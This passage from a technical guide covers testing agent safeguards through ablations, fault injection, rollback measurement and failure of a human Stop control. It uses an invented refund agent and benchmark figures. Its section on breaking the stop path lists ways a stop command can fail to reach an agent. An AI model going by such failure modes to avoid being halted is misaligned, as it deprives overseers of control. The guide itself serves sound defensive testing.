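| Without switching tools | 78% | 0% | No recoveries |

In the table, recovery was more frequent without rollback, but Or writes in the discussion that rollback makes recovery more frequent. The accompanying text also suggests that rollback on its own can enable recovery, although no version in the table used rollback alone.

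Removing rollback changed how often the controller detected a problem, so the two recovery rates in the table refer to different sets of episodes. With rollback, there were roughly 3 recoveries among 95 detected episodes, and without it, roughly 13 among 120. Dividing by all 120 episodes in each condition is fairer, and gives about 2.5 per cent with rollback and 11 per cent without. The recovery rate is still lower with rollback, but three recoveries are very few to base a conclusion on.

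The slower recovery without rollback is harder to interpret because the average of 9.62 steps covers only the episodes that recovered. About ten of these may be difficult cases in which the full controller never recovered, which would raise the average even if no individual recovery took longer. A team that compares the average duration of its rollbacks with and without some component could be misled in the same way, so it should also report how many rollbacks never finished.

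A plausible reason rollback did so badly is that the search tool stayed faulty for the rest of the episode, so an agent that returned to an earlier state would soon receive the same misleading evidence. Switching tools addressed the cause, and no episode recovered without it. Similarly, rolling back a refund agent achieves little if the returns list that misled it is still wrong when the agent restarts. "Recovery" here means only that the mismatch score fell below a threshold, and the experiment didn't involve undoing anything outside the agent.

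### Putting the fault back

An ablation removes a safeguard while leaving the fault in place. A tester can also do the reverse, keeping the safeguard and reintroducing the fault it was built to catch. Software engineers call this mutation testing, because the tester deliberately alters, or mutates, working code. On their software-writing platform, Shaikh and colleagues require any guard added after an incident to raise the alarm when someone reintroduces the original condition. Under this rule, the team deleted the two guards that no deliberate fault could make fail, because their passing was not evidence of anything.

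For the refund agent, suppose a developer adds a guard against refunds for orders that nobody returned. The reverse test takes four steps:

1. Run the agent on a valid return and confirm that the guard lets the refund through.
2. In the isolated copy, break the code that looks up returns so that the agent requests a refund for an unreturned order.
3. Confirm that the guard blocks this refund, and that its log gives the missing return as the reason.
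4. Repair the lookup and confirm that valid refunds go through again.

The log matters because if the broken lookup crashes the whole program, no refund goes out, but the guard may never have run. Shaikh and colleagues count a planted fault as detected only if they can attribute the detection to the rule under test. Otherwise, they point out, altering an essential piece of code would make the system appear safe when nobody had demonstrated that it was.

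Whether to delete a guard that never reacts depends on why it doesn't. A change elsewhere may have made the condition impossible, so the guard only clutters the code. The guard may be reading the wrong signal and need repair. Or the tester may not have tried the right fault. Shaikh and colleagues can reasonably delete guards on a platform where a missed problem results in a failed component. For a guard on payments, finding the reason first would be wiser.

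Reverting a repair is also a good way to check explanations. Some of the team's diagnoses seemed reasonable to people who knew the system well but were wrong when the team measured what had happened. They had blamed one component for publishing events twice, but it was working correctly. They had also suspected that a retry mechanism was missing, but it was there and had activated twice during the run they were examining.

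### Where the method runs out

Nearly all of these experiments involved simulated services or an agent built for the test. The exception is a comparison that Shaikh and colleagues made in production. Their platform has a mode that skips many of the usual testing steps, for components too large to divide. Runs in this mode were the first to produce a live preview of the finished application. However, the team chose the mode for large components instead of assigning it at random, so these runs also did different work from the runs with all the steps. The platform was also changing for other reasons at the time. The comparison therefore doesn't show that the testing steps were useless or harmful.

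The comparison exposed hidden dependencies. One run passed every check except the last and failed because that check still required a record that only an omitted step would have produced. Shaikh and colleagues changed the final check so that it no longer requires the record in this mode. Someone who only counted failures would have wrongly attributed this one to the missing safeguard.

A simulated service can make a stop look better than it is. If the stand-in for the payment provider accepts every cancellation immediately, the 72-point effect measured in an ablation may shrink with a real provider that takes a minute to respond or refuses cancellations at weekends. The shop can't safely repeat the runs with the stop off on live payments, but it can repeat those with the stop on in the provider's test environment, if there is one, and compare the rate of harm that still gets through with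 the 3 per cent in the simulation. A much higher rate would mean that the simulation had left something out.

The measured effect also depends on the situations in the test. If the tester always presses Stop between two tool calls, the result won't apply to a press during a long call. A mechanism for a rare emergency will show no effect in 200 ordinary runs, because none of them contains the emergency. That result is a poor reason to delete the mechanism. Staging the emergency would test it better.

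People may behave differently when they know a mechanism exists, and a scripted test cannot measure this. Staff who trust the Stop button may approve refunds less carefully, which would produce more mistakes for the stop to catch. The 72 points compare two versions of the software under the same mistakes, so they don't estimate how much money the shop would lose in a year with and without the stop.

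An ablation removes a mechanism completely, but in use a mechanism may fail partway. For example, the harness may crash after cancelling a payment but before deleting the shipping job. Runs with the mechanism on or off don't include such a failure unless the tester causes it deliberately.

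## Injecting failures to test recovery

Fault injection means causing a failure on purpose at a chosen moment. Waiting for a natural failure rarely works, because many faults are too rare, too dependent on timing or too dangerous to reproduce on a live system. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) makes this point about communication faults between agents.

For the refund agent, the tester can put a small proxy between the harness and the stand-in payment provider. The proxy can drop a request before it arrives, deliver the request but drop the reply, or kill the harness at a chosen point. It should record every fault it causes, because a run in which the fault never happened doesn't test recovery. In *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, Xu (2026) had to run a new set of trials because the first set, 500 trials with lost or delayed replies on each of two computers, had no such record.

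### One refund, failed at five moments

Suppose a single call to the shop's payment tool sends the provider a request to pay the customer $80 and then writes the ledger entry. Sah and colleagues list five points at which such a call can fail.

| Moment of failure | What has changed | What the agent sees | Correct response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | Nothing | An error or a timeout | Send the request again |
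| During the change | The provider has accepted the payment, but the ledger has no entry | An error or a timeout | Find out which half happened, then add the missing entry or cancel the payment |
| After the change, before confirmation | Both records | A timeout | Look at the provider's list, or repeat the request with the same idempotency key |
| After confirmation, before the checkpoint | Both records | No error: after a restart, the older checkpoint lists the refund as still to do | Check the provider's list before paying, or use the same key |
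| During the compensating action | The payment, and perhaps its cancellation | An error from the cancellation | Check the payment's status, repeat the cancellation if necessary, and call a person if the outcome stays unclear |

The same timeout can occur when none, half or all of the work has been done. If every injected failure comes before the change, an agent that always retries gets a perfect score, and if every failure comes after it, so does an agent that never retries. The tester therefore needs to inject both kinds of failure, with identical error messages.

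Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, built matched pairs of cases that differed only in whether the service had carried out the timed-out request. The agents' first action after the timeout was the same in 87 per cent of pairs. Two runs of the same case agreed 82 per cent of the time, so the agents apparently could not tell from the error message whether the request had been carried out.

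A crash before the checkpoint is harder to handle because the restarted agent has no sign that anything went wrong. The harness can guard against this by recording each request before sending it and building the key from the return number, because a random key held only in memory would be lost in the crash.

Compensating actions need the same protection as the original ones. If the reply to a reversing ledger entry gets lost and the harness writes a second one, the ledger is wrong in the other direction. The tester can check that the ledger contains exactly one reversing entry, as required. The invented provider allows cancellation for only 30 minutes, so a harness that keeps retrying a broken connection has to hand the case to a person while it can still be cancelled, for example by telephone.

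### Recovery rates in UndoBench

Sah and colleagues ran every task in pairs, once normally and once with an injected fault, using the same seed and starting data. A plain success rate under faults would mix agents that failed to recover with agents that could not do the task anyway. The pairs separate the two:

conditional recovery rate = pairs that succeed both with and without the fault / pairs that succeed without the fault

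A run with an injected fault succeeds only if it reaches the goal with no duplicate or missing effects. The researchers check this with the two oracles described earlier.

The benchmark has 36 workflows, such as renewing a subscription, changing a database's structure and paging an on-call engineer, and 12 of the 36 were held out for the final test. In the main study, two small open-weight Llama models worked through these 12 with two agent frameworks, three recovery methods and 20 seeds. This made 2,880 pairs of runs, each with one run that included a fault and one that did not. The fault always came after the change but before confirmation. The agents succeeded without the fault in 2,406 pairs (83.54 per cent). In 1,124 of those pairs they also succeeded with the fault, a conditional recovery rate of 46.72 per cent.

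Agents failed one storage workflow in all 240 attempts made without an injected fault. Their failures on it with the fault are therefore not evidence about recovery, and the conditional rate excludes them from its denominator.

All three methods repeat a failed call. Under naive retry, the harness repeats the call up to three times after any error. The second method adds an idempotency key. The third keeps a local journal of calls, but in this benchmark it could not query the remote services or reverse anything.

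| Method | Conditional recovery rate | Runs with a duplicate effect |
|---|---|---|
| Naive retry | 42.77% | 53.33% |
| Idempotency keys | 53.49% | 45.42% |
| Local journal | 43.89% | 51.67% |

Keys helped little overall because only three of the 12 workflows used a service that checked them. On those three, every capable pair recovered. Recovery on the subscription renewal rose from 40 to 100 per cent, and on an international wire transfer from 65 to 100 per cent. Three other workflows prevented duplicates without keys, for example because Git rejects a second tag with the same name. On five of the remaining six, retrying duplicated the change every time, with or without a key.

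Sah and colleagues then tried two commercially hosted models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2. Their success rate without faults was 79.20 per cent across the three methods. Under naive retry, their conditional recovery rate was only 21.48 per cent (163 of 759 pairs), and 58 per cent of the runs with a fault produced a duplicate. These models did worse than the small Llama models, so using a more capable model evidently does not fix the problems caused by a harness that repeats calls blindly.

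### How the moment of failure changes the result

Four of the workflows make several changes, so a fault can interrupt them halfway. The hosted models ran these workflows with faults injected at three moments and with a fourth method, which checks whether a change has happened before repeating it. The table gives conditional recovery rates.

| Method | Before the change | During the change | After it, before confirmation |
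|---|---|---|---|
| Naive retry | 77.17% | 0% | 43.13% |
| Idempotency keys | 77.42% | 0% | 45.98% |
| Local journal | 76.68% | 0% | 45.57% |
| Check before retry | 76.92% | 25.89% | 75.00% |

When a fault occurs before the change, the recovery methods hardly differ because repeating the action is safe. Across all 12 workflows, no capable pair produced a duplicate in this case, and naive retry recovered 78.44 per cent. When the fault occurred just after the change, naive retry recovered 21.48 per cent. A team that injects only refused connections, which fail before the change, would see the higher figure and miss most of the danger.

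Three methods never recovered from an interrupted change. The fourth recovered every time on a cloud deployment but never on the other three workflows, which explains its overall recovery rate of 25.89 per cent. In the cloud case, the check found the new version of the service already in place, so the method skipped the repeat and switched customers to that version. In the Git workflow, the interrupted command left a lock file that blocked further commands, and the method had no way to remove it. The storage service's ordinary lookup did not show the half-finished upload, so the harness uploaded the file again. In the database, a half-finished change had left tables that did not match the list of completed changes.

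To recover from these failures, the refund agent has to find out what happened, and it also needs a tool that adds a missing ledger entry without paying again. A key on the payment request prevents a second payment, but it doesn't add the entry.

The check-before-retry method looks even better in another UndoBench test with lost confirmations, where it recovered every capable pair. On seven of the workflows, it could not check whether the change had happened, so it did not retry. This was always the right choice because every fault came after the change. If some faults had come before the change with the same error message, not retrying would have left customers without refunds.

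### Keys work when the services honour them

Sah and colleagues changed the services in all 12 simulated workflows to honour keys, so that missing support would not hide how much keys help. For the hosted models, recovery after a lost confirmation rose from 33.20 to 97.24 per cent (741 of 762 capable pairs), and none of the 960 runs with a fault produced a duplicate.

Of the 21 failures, 17 involved an invalid request or response at the model's provider before the agent had called any tool. The injected fault could not have occurred by then, so these 17 are weak evidence about recovery. Without them, the success rate would be 741 of 745, or 99.5 per cent. In the other four, the key prevented the duplicate, but the model then produced an unusable tool call.

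A shop can't add support for idempotency keys to another company's payment service, but it can test for that support by sending the same refund request twice with the same key in the provider's test environment and counting the refunds. The harness sending a key doesn't show that the service uses it, since most services in the main UndoBench study ignored the key.

### How firm the UndoBench results are

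The comparisons between methods are less certain than they look from the thousands of runs, because the test has only 12 workflows and repeating one with 20 seeds does not create 20 independent workflows. In the main study, keys led naive retry by 10.72 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from zero to 24 points. After correction for multiple comparisons, which guards against lucky results, the p-value was 1.00. For the hosted models, the lead was 11.73 points, and the correction raised the p-value from 0.0176 to 0.0528, just above the usual limit of 0.05.

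The evidence for an effect of timing is stronger. Moving the fault from before the change to just after it lowered recovery under naive retry by 57 points, with an interval from 28 to 85. The gain from making every service honour keys is also large enough to take seriously, although the researchers present it as descriptive. They added the check-before-retry method after the main study, so its results need confirmation.

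Sah and colleagues did not test failures before the checkpoint, which their harness could not reproduce faithfully, or failures during a compensating action, which they leave to future work. UndoBench also did not compare any methods that undo completed work. The researchers left out checkpoint restore because they could not take a snapshot of a remote payment service, and compensating actions because the agents had no reverse operations available. The results therefore cover carrying on safely after a failure, not reversing completed work.

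Xu tested a case close to the missing checkpoint, in which the software crashed after a change had reached a test database but before the software had recorded it as complete. The full version keeps a durable list of actions and, after a restart, checks the database to find out what happened. It resolved all 100 crashes. With that check turned off, all 100 outcomes stayed uncertain, although keys still prevented every duplicate. In the shop's case, nobody would know whether the customer had received her refund, though she would never receive it twice.

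The full version of this protection handled only about one-seventh as many actions per second as the simplest version. Xu's trials reuse 24 constructed cases on a small local system, and the paper has a single author and has not been peer reviewed. The trials show the difference between preventing duplicates and recovering, but the slowdown in a real payment system could be quite different.

### What other benchmarks inject

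"Fault tolerance" can mean very different things depending on where testers inject faults and what they measure. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) injects faults into the replies that agents receive from tools. AgentChaos, a fault-injection tool released in 2026, injects them into the AI model's replies. Li injects them into simulated services and records every change.

| Study | Injected faults | What counts as success | Main result |
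|---|---|---|---|
| Sah and colleagues | Tool calls interrupted at three moments | Goal reached, each effect exactly once | 21% recovery after a lost confirmation, with hosted models and naive retry |
| Li | Twelve conditions, including lost, delayed and doubled requests | Each effect exactly once in the ledger | Leading models duplicated the change in 0.5% of episodes after a lost confirmation, 56% with a delayed request and 74% with a doubled one |
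| Gupta | Timeouts, rate limits, incomplete replies, changed data formats | Correct final state | Recovery from 38 of 47 faults with one agent design and 35 of 52 with another |
| AgentChaos | Errors, delays, and cut-off or corrupted text in model replies | Correct answer to a benchmark task | Success falls by up to about 50 percentage points |

Gupta's recovery rates of 81 and 67 per cent are much higher than UndoBench's, but the test was easier. In Gupta's published procedure, a timeout replaces the tool call, so nothing has changed and a retry is always safe. Agents passed 79 of 80 episodes with timeouts alone and 75 of 80 with rate limits, the most damaging fault, so the ranking of faults depends on a few episodes. The models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, are also old.

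The AgentChaos project page reports that cut-off replies did more harm than outright errors, because systems detect an error and retry but treat a shortened reply as complete. A refund agent could make the same mistake with a list of returns that ends halfway. The largest losses in the benchmark came in MapCoder, a programming system in which agents pass work along a fixed sequence. On one test, its success rate fell by 48.61 points with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The benchmark scores answers to programming, mathematics and knowledge questions, so it can't show whether an agent sent money twice.

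Li found far fewer duplicates after lost confirmations than UndoBench did. In Li's tests, six leading models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, duplicated the change in 0.5 per cent of episodes, compared with 58 per cent of runs for UndoBench's hosted models under naive retry. The main reason is probably who decides to retry. In Li's basic setup, the model receives the timeout and usually checks what happened before acting. In UndoBench's naive method, the harness repeats the call automatically. When Li added automatic retries of the kind common in client software, the share of episodes in which everything happened exactly once fell from 72 to 50 per cent. Before testing an agent's judgement, a tester should therefore check whether a library underneath it already repeats failed payments.

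Li's models also had an explicit instruction to do everything exactly once. In episodes where a lookup could have shown whether a change had already been made, removing that instruction raised the rate of duplicated changes from 29 to 51 per cent for weaker models and from 4 to 7 per cent for leading models.

### When checking is not enough

A lookup shows whether a request took effect only if the change is already visible. Li proves that an agent relying on lookups alone cannot be safe when requests can arrive late. Suppose a refund request times out at noon. It may be lost, or it may be stuck in a queue and go through at 12:30. Until then, the provider's list looks the same in both cases. An agent that always completes a lost refund must resend the request at some point, say at 12:05. It will also resend the request if the original is only delayed, and the customer will receive two refunds.

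If the provider guarantees a maximum delay, the harness can wait that long and then check. With a fixed delay of 90 seconds, waiting two minutes gave exactly-once results in 99 per cent of Li's episodes. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, waiting an hour gave only 84 per cent. Using idempotency keys on every write gave 92 per cent without the wait. The remaining duplicates came from agents that had sent the first request without a key or changed the key on the retry.

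A doubled request is worse for the agent because it produces no error. The network delivers the request twice, and the first reply reports success. Only a key sent with the original request prevents the second change. Across the faults Li tested, offering keys on every write reduced the duplicate rate from 28 to 4 per cent. This agrees with the UndoBench result, although the team and tasks were different.

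Li also found that one safeguard increased GPT-6 Sol's duplicate rate when requests were delayed, from 50 to 71 per cent. A guard in the harness notified the model that identical retries would be checked first. The model then relied on this check, which could not detect the delayed request, and asked a person for help in 3 per cent of episodes instead of 12. Testers should therefore repeat the ablation for each fault, because a mechanism that helps with one may do harm with another.

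These percentages don't predict how often a particular agent will fail in use, because the tester decides how often each fault occurs. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) bases its mix of faults on incidents in 1,774 public software repositories for MCP, a standard for connecting agents to tools. It still recommends treating the result as a stress test, because public incident reports are a biased sample. A company could start from its own logs and add the rare faults that would do it the most damage.

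### Breaking the stop itself

The benchmarks above inject failures into tools, services and models, but not into the channel that carries the stop command. Xu's benchmark does include pausing and stopping a run among its faults, and counts them in a combined recovery score. This tests whether work resumes correctly after a stop, but not whether the stop command arrives when the network is down.

AWS's *AGENTREL06-BP03 Regularly test degraded system performance*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, recommends written criteria for each failure: which fallback should start, how much loss of service is acceptable and how long recovery may take. For the refund agent, the criteria for four faults in the stop path might look like this:

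| Fault | How to cause it | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Lost command | The proxy drops the message from the Stop button | The screen shows "not confirmed", and the button's software resends the command until the harness confirms it |
| Dead controller | The tester kills the service that passes on stop commands, then presses Stop | The harness blocks new payments within 30 seconds |
| Expired operator login | The person on call tries to stop the agent with an expired account | The screen shows the refusal at once, and an emergency route works |
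| Crash during the stop | The tester kills the harness after it cancels the payment but before it deletes the shipping job | The restarted harness finishes the stop before it does anything else |

A lost stop command is easier to handle than a lost payment request because stopping twice does no harm. The software can keep resending the command without checking whether it has already arrived. A delayed Resume is more dangerous because it could restart the agent after staff have pressed Stop again. If staff commands are numbered in order, the harness can prevent this by ignoring any command older than the latest one it has obeyed. To test this, the proxy holds back a Resume, lets a newer Stop through and then releases the Resume.

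A dead controller sends no stop command, and neither does a working one when nobody wants to stop the agent. A harness that runs until it receives a stop command will therefore carry on in both cases. In a safer design, the controller permits the harness to make payments for 30 seconds at a time and renews that permission every ten seconds. At the earlier rate of 20 mistaken refunds a minute, at most ten more go out after the last renewal. The harness should measure the 30 seconds on a clock that nobody can set back, and check the permission immediately before each payment.

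This safety reduces availability somewhat, because a long controller outage also halts legitimate refunds, as an outage of Khan's external gate does. Xu's software does not mark an action as complete without saved evidence, and when Xu made saving that evidence fail, 75 of 100 actions stayed unresolved. The tester should therefore try both a ten-second outage, which should not stop anything, and one of several minutes.

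Expired logins are easy to overlook because staff rarely use an emergency account. The automatic expiry that limits an agent's access can also lock out the person who needs to stop the agent. The person on call should test the stop procedure from a locked computer, with the account as it is that night, rather than leaving the test to an administrator who has been logged in all day. The tester should repeat the test with the company's login service switched off, because the Stop button and the page for revoking the agent's credentials may both depend on it.

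The operator may also fail to respond. In Li's small test, the duplicate rate was no higher when the operator never answered requests for help (26 per cent) than when the operator replied (28 per cent). The equivalent test for the refund agent is to leave an approval request unanswered over a weekend and confirm that no payment goes out and that the harness alerts somebody else.

To finish a stop after a crash, the harness needs a record that survives the crash. It should save "stop requested" before it cancels anything, then mark each step as done when it completes it. After a restart, it can read the record, see that the shipping job is still waiting, and delete the job. The tester should kill the harness once after every step, because a harness that recovers from a crash after the first step may still fail to delete the job if it crashes after the second.

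UndoBench and most of these tests inject one fault at a time, but staff usually press Stop because something has already gone wrong. At least one trial should combine a fault with a stop by having the proxy drop the provider's reply to a payment and the tester press Stop while the outcome is unknown. The harness must not resend the payment to find out what happened. It should report the payment as uncertain, look it up in the provider's list, and leave any reversal to the rollback.

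## Measuring how much a rollback restores

When a rollback tool reports "restore succeeded", it usually means only that the tool loaded a saved copy without an error. The refund agent's payment and courier booking are not part of any such copy. To measure how much was restored, the tester has to compare each affected system with its state before the agent acted.

### What a checkpoint leaves out

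Rewinding an agent to a checkpoint often leaves some of its changes in place. Claude Code lets users return to an earlier point in a session, but Anthropic warns in the documentation that this doesn't restore files the agent changed by running bash commands on the computer's command line. Checkpoints in Anthropic's toolkit for building agents likewise track only the changes an agent makes with three file-editing tools, according to the company's *Rewind file changes with checkpointing*. A rewind can therefore bring back a paragraph that the agent cut with an editing tool, but not a file that it deleted from the command line.

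Replit now states that a rollback restores the code but, by default, not the database. Users can tick an option to include the development database. Restoring the production database, where Jason Lemkin lost his data in 2025, requires a separate procedure.

*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an unusually exact list of what its software does and doesn't restore. The software saves an agent's context and working folder throughout a task and lets the agent return to an earlier point. It restores ordinary task files, deletes caches, and leaves files containing passwords and keys as they are. It doesn't restore empty folders or most file permissions. If the working folder is a Git repository, the files return to their earlier versions but the agent's commits stay in the history, so the two no longer match. The software also doesn't undo network requests or calls to outside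 services.

Those outside effects need compensating actions, which ready-made software rarely supplies. *Exercised, Rarely Recovered* (2026) reviewed public reports on 50 agent systems, 12 of them research prototypes. None of the other 38 offered compensating actions for an agent's outside effects. Two of them, Langflow and Letta, clean up only their own records after a failed step. In three of the research prototypes, compensation for outside effects had been evaluated. Public reports can miss a feature, but a shop should expect to write its own code for cancelling payments and courier bookings.

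An effect outside the checkpoint can also spoil later work, as Shaikh and colleagues found on their software-writing platform. Agents there work in a temporary layer on top of the real files, so a failed attempt leaves those files unchanged. The team had put one service's event log outside this layer because a cleanliness check would otherwise have reverted it, so nothing ever emptied the log. Over four hours and six test runs, it collected 21 events. (The published figures are slightly inconsistent, since six runs of three events each make 18.) A test that expected one event found three because it also counted events left over from earlier runs. The component under test was correct, and no change to its code could have made the test pass.

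Shaikh and colleagues then found 35 such logs on disk, the oldest four days old. They list four other kinds of effect that escape the temporary layer: installed packages, writes to the services' databases, scripts that run after each file change, and paid calls to AI models. A comparison limited to the working folder would have missed all of these.

### Comparing the records before and after

For the refund agent, a rollback test has six steps:

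1. Read the independent record of each of the five effects, and copy everything else that the agent can change.
2. Let the agent process the refund, then read the records again. Only effects that appear here count, because a rollback deserves no credit for undoing a payment that never went out.
3. Have a colleague make a legitimate change, such as adding a phone number to the customer's record.
4. Start the rollback and time it. Read the records when it reports that it has finished, and again after the two-hour watch for retries and queued jobs.
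5. Compare each effect with its requirement, then look for any other difference from the starting state. The colleague's phone number should be the only one that the rollback requirements don't explain.
6. Approve the same refund again, let the agent continue from the restored state, and check that every effect now happens exactly once.

The last step can expose a conflict between rollback and idempotency keys. Suppose the harness builds its key from the return number. Staff roll back a refund, then decide that the customer was entitled to it and approve it again. Because the key is the same, the provider returns the stored result of the first payment, which is now cancelled, and the customer gets nothing. Building the key from both the return number and the approval number avoids this.

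Some evidence suggests that this kind of conflict would be common. In *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) examined recorded AppWorld runs in which a block of the agent's code had failed after making some of its changes. They found that if the harness had treated every repeat of an identical successful call as a duplicate, it would have misclassified about 250 changes that the tasks required. For example, an agent that had emptied a shopping cart sometimes had to add the same product again.

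Trofimov and Novikov's study also shows how comparing database copies can give wrong results. They replayed 200 episodes and saved copies of the databases before the failed block, after it and at the end of the run. At first their software skipped large tables, so it never found any difference between shopping carts. Some copies were empty, which made existing data look deleted. They also initially labelled seven episodes harmless because the copies matched, although the agent had written to tables that the copies didn't include.

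In a rollback test, this kind of blind spot would look like a perfect restoration. Trofimov and Novikov found several of the faults with positive controls, cases where the tester already knows that something changed. Step 2 can serve as a positive control. If the comparison doesn't show all five effects after the agent has processed the refund, the tester should fix the comparison before trusting any result from step 5.

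A rollback can also work from one starting state and fail from another. Suppose an agent sets a time limit to 60 seconds. If the limit was 30 seconds before, the undo has to restore that value, but if there was no limit, it has to delete the setting. *EvoUndo* (Sah, Jain and colleagues, 2026) tested this with agents that modify their own harness. For each of 600 tasks, a language model wrote one modification and a way to undo it. To pass, the undo had to work in at least 19 of 20 hidden test states similar to the original, and in at least 19 of another 20 with a different structure. Any lasting change beyond the modification's declared effects also counted as a failure.

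| Result | Tasks |
|---|---|
| The modification did not do its job | 122 |
| It did its job and passed the recovery test | 281 |
| It did its job but failed the recovery test | 197 |

Of the 478 modifications that worked, 197 (41 per cent) failed the recovery test. A team that tested only whether the modifications worked would have accepted all 478.

Most of those failures came from missing undo commands. The original set covered settings, prompts, tool lists and routing but not, for example, files or network connections. With that set, even a search program with access to the earlier state could undo only 48 of the 197 modifications, compared with 191 with a larger set. The experiment used a model of a harness, not live services. The test checked only the final state, so it would have missed damage that appeared during the undo and then vanished.

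The refund test should likewise start from several states. The customer's record might have no earlier note, a long one, or one that a colleague is editing. The shop might also have rolled back the same return once before.

### Recovery completeness

There appears to be no agreed measure of how much an agent's rollback restores. Ding and colleagues point out that database engineers have long set targets for how much recent data a recovery may lose and how long it may take, but that research on agents' memory has not adopted them. Those targets would not cover a courier booking in any case. The following is a working definition, not a published standard:

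recovery completeness = recoverable effects undone or offset / all recoverable effects

Recoverable effects are the reversible and compensatable ones in the inventory. The fraction excludes irreversible effects because including them would keep even a faultless rollback below 100 per cent. The tester reports the share of irreversible effects separately, because if nine out of ten of an agent's effects are irreversible, a rollback with perfect completeness still recovers only one in ten.

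In this invented trial, staff order a rollback 15 minutes after the payment, when all five effects have committed.

| Effect | Recoverable | State after the rollback | Undone or offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ledger entry | Yes | One reversing entry | Yes |
| Payment of $80 | Yes | Reversed twice | Yes |
| Note in the customer's record | Yes | Gone, and the colleague's phone number is still there | Yes |
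| Courier booking | Yes | Still active | No |
| E-mail to the customer | No | Still in her mailbox, followed by a correction | Not counted |

One of the five effects, or 20 per cent, was irreversible. The rollback undid or offset three of the four recoverable effects, so its recovery completeness is 75 per cent.

The rollback also caused new damage. The provider cancelled the payment, but its reply got lost, and the harness then tried to recover the money by charging $80 to the customer's card. She is now $80 worse off than before she asked to return the lamp. Recovery completeness counts only the effects that the agent left behind, so the tester has to report new damage alongside it.

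The result also depends on how the tester counts. Here the payment counts as a success because the rollback did reverse it, and the extra charge is recorded as damage. A tester who accepted only the exact state set out in the requirements would count the payment as a failure and get 50 per cent. Either rule is defensible as long as the tester chooses it before the trial and reports the double reversal.

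The tester should also decide whether each effect is recoverable as of the moment when staff order the rollback. Suppose a slow rollback deals with the ledger, the note and the courier, but doesn't reach the payment until the provider's 30 minutes are over. If the tester classifies the effects when the rollback is ordered, it recovered three out of four. If the tester waits until the rollback ends, the payment has become irreversible and is no longer counted, so the same rollback scores three out of three and gains 25 percentage points because it was slow.

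The formula weights every effect equally, although a leftover note matters less than a missing $80. Weights in dollars would help with payments, but the tester would have to make up a dollar value for an e-mail. Listing each effect that the rollback missed is simpler. Over many trials, an average of 75 per cent could mean that every rollback misses the courier, or that a quarter of the rollbacks restore nothing. The tester should therefore also report how many trials ended with everything recoverable undone and no new damage. A few trials without the rollback can also show whether some effects disappear by themselves.

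The result also includes the time from the command until the last effect of the rollback, which the requirements limit to two minutes, and the amount of lost work. Lost work consists of legitimate changes that the rollback erased and correct steps that the agent has to repeat. Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents*, measured repeated steps in small scripted tasks. When an eight-step task failed at the last step, starting again from the beginning took 16 step attempts in total, while restoring the latest checkpoint took nine.

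Zhang and Liu kept their count of attempts outside the state that a rollback restores. The shop should do the same with its counters. If the breaker's count of suspicious refunds were part of the checkpoint, every rollback would set it back, and an agent that kept making the same mistake might never trip the breaker.

### When a finished task hides a bad restore

Research on rollback usually measures whether the agent finishes its task afterwards. Zhuang and colleagues tested AgentRewind on 82 engineering assignments with the model GPT-5.4. Agents that could rewind completed 87.8 per cent of them, compared with 62.2 per cent for agents that could only continue. This is good evidence that rewinding helps agents finish, but it doesn't show how much of the earlier state the rewind restored, because an agent can often work around whatever wasn't restored.

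In one of their cases, an agent had to repair a software library for astronomical images and catalogue a set of image files, six of which were deliberately malformed to test that the library rejected them. The agent ran the catalogue program with the wrong setting, and the program overwrote all six with valid images. The agent had no way to rewind, so it later made new malformed files. The library correctly rejected these, so a test of its behaviour alone would have found nothing wrong, but their contents differed from the originals. The run met nine of the ten requirements.

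Starting over also failed, in this case because it lost too much work. Each restart fully recovered the original files but discarded the finished repairs, and none of 26 restarts met all ten requirements. AgentRewind returned to the point just before the catalogue program ran, which recovered the originals and kept the repairs, and that run met all ten.

Zhang and Liu designed an experiment in which a rollback restores the wrong version of a document, but neither comparing the restored file with its saved copy nor checking the final document reveals the mistake. They saved an approved document, had a model produce a worse version that a validator rejected, and saved that version too. They then simulated a failure and tested two recovery rules, one that restored the newest saved version and one that restored the newest approved version. In all 20 pairs of runs, the first rule restored the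 rejected document. The restored file matched its saved copy exactly each time, and the model then repaired it, so all 20 final documents passed.

The first rule scored perfectly on exact restoration and task success, although it chose the wrong version in every run. It always takes the newest version, which in this experiment was always the rejected one, so the result doesn't show how often real systems make this mistake. It does show why the tester reads the records in step 4 of the refund test, before the agent resumes. By the end of step 6, the agent might already have repaired some of what the rollback got wrong.

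### When restoring the old state does harm

A rollback can do harm by erasing later work or leading the agent to repeat a payment. Even a rollback that restores exactly what it should can do harm if something else already depends on the result it removes.

*DART* (Yang, Li et al., 2026) describes an assistant that searches three people's calendars for free times, then picks one and sends invitations. The calendar data later turns out to have been out of date. The software can restore the state from before the search and repeat the search, but the invitations have already been sent, and the new search may not offer that time. The refund agent could cause a similar problem. If the customer has already handed over the lamp, cancelling the payment leaves her with neither the lamp nor the money, even though the provider still allows the cancellation.

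Before restoring anything, DART checks whether completed later work has used the result that the rollback would discard. If so, it looks for another checkpoint that leaves this work valid, and if there is none, it reruns the whole task. Yang and colleagues compared DART with a checkpoint restore built on LangGraph and with rerunning the whole task. In a scheduling task with later work already committed, the LangGraph version failed every time. DART succeeded after repeating one action, while a full rerun succeeded but repeated about 25. In a navigation task, all three methods worked.

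Yang and colleagues also reviewed 47 recovery decisions by DART. It had allowed 35 rollbacks and blocked 12, and they judged every decision correct. But people had written and reviewed the rules about which steps depend on which, and the researchers injected failures only at points where the software could see them. A shop would have to write such rules for its own agent, and a missing rule would allow a harmful rollback. Yang and colleagues call a complete rerun "always safe", which seems too optimistic outside a test environment, because a rerun with a real mail server could send everyone a second invitation.

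Restoring only part of the state can be worse than restoring none. In another test of AgentRewind, Zhuang and colleagues returned the agent's context to an earlier point but left its files as they were. Success fell to 43.9 per cent, compared with 62.2 per cent for agents with no rewind, probably because the agent no longer remembered making the changes it found in its files. The refund agent would have the same problem if restoring a checkpoint reset its conversation but did not reverse the payment.

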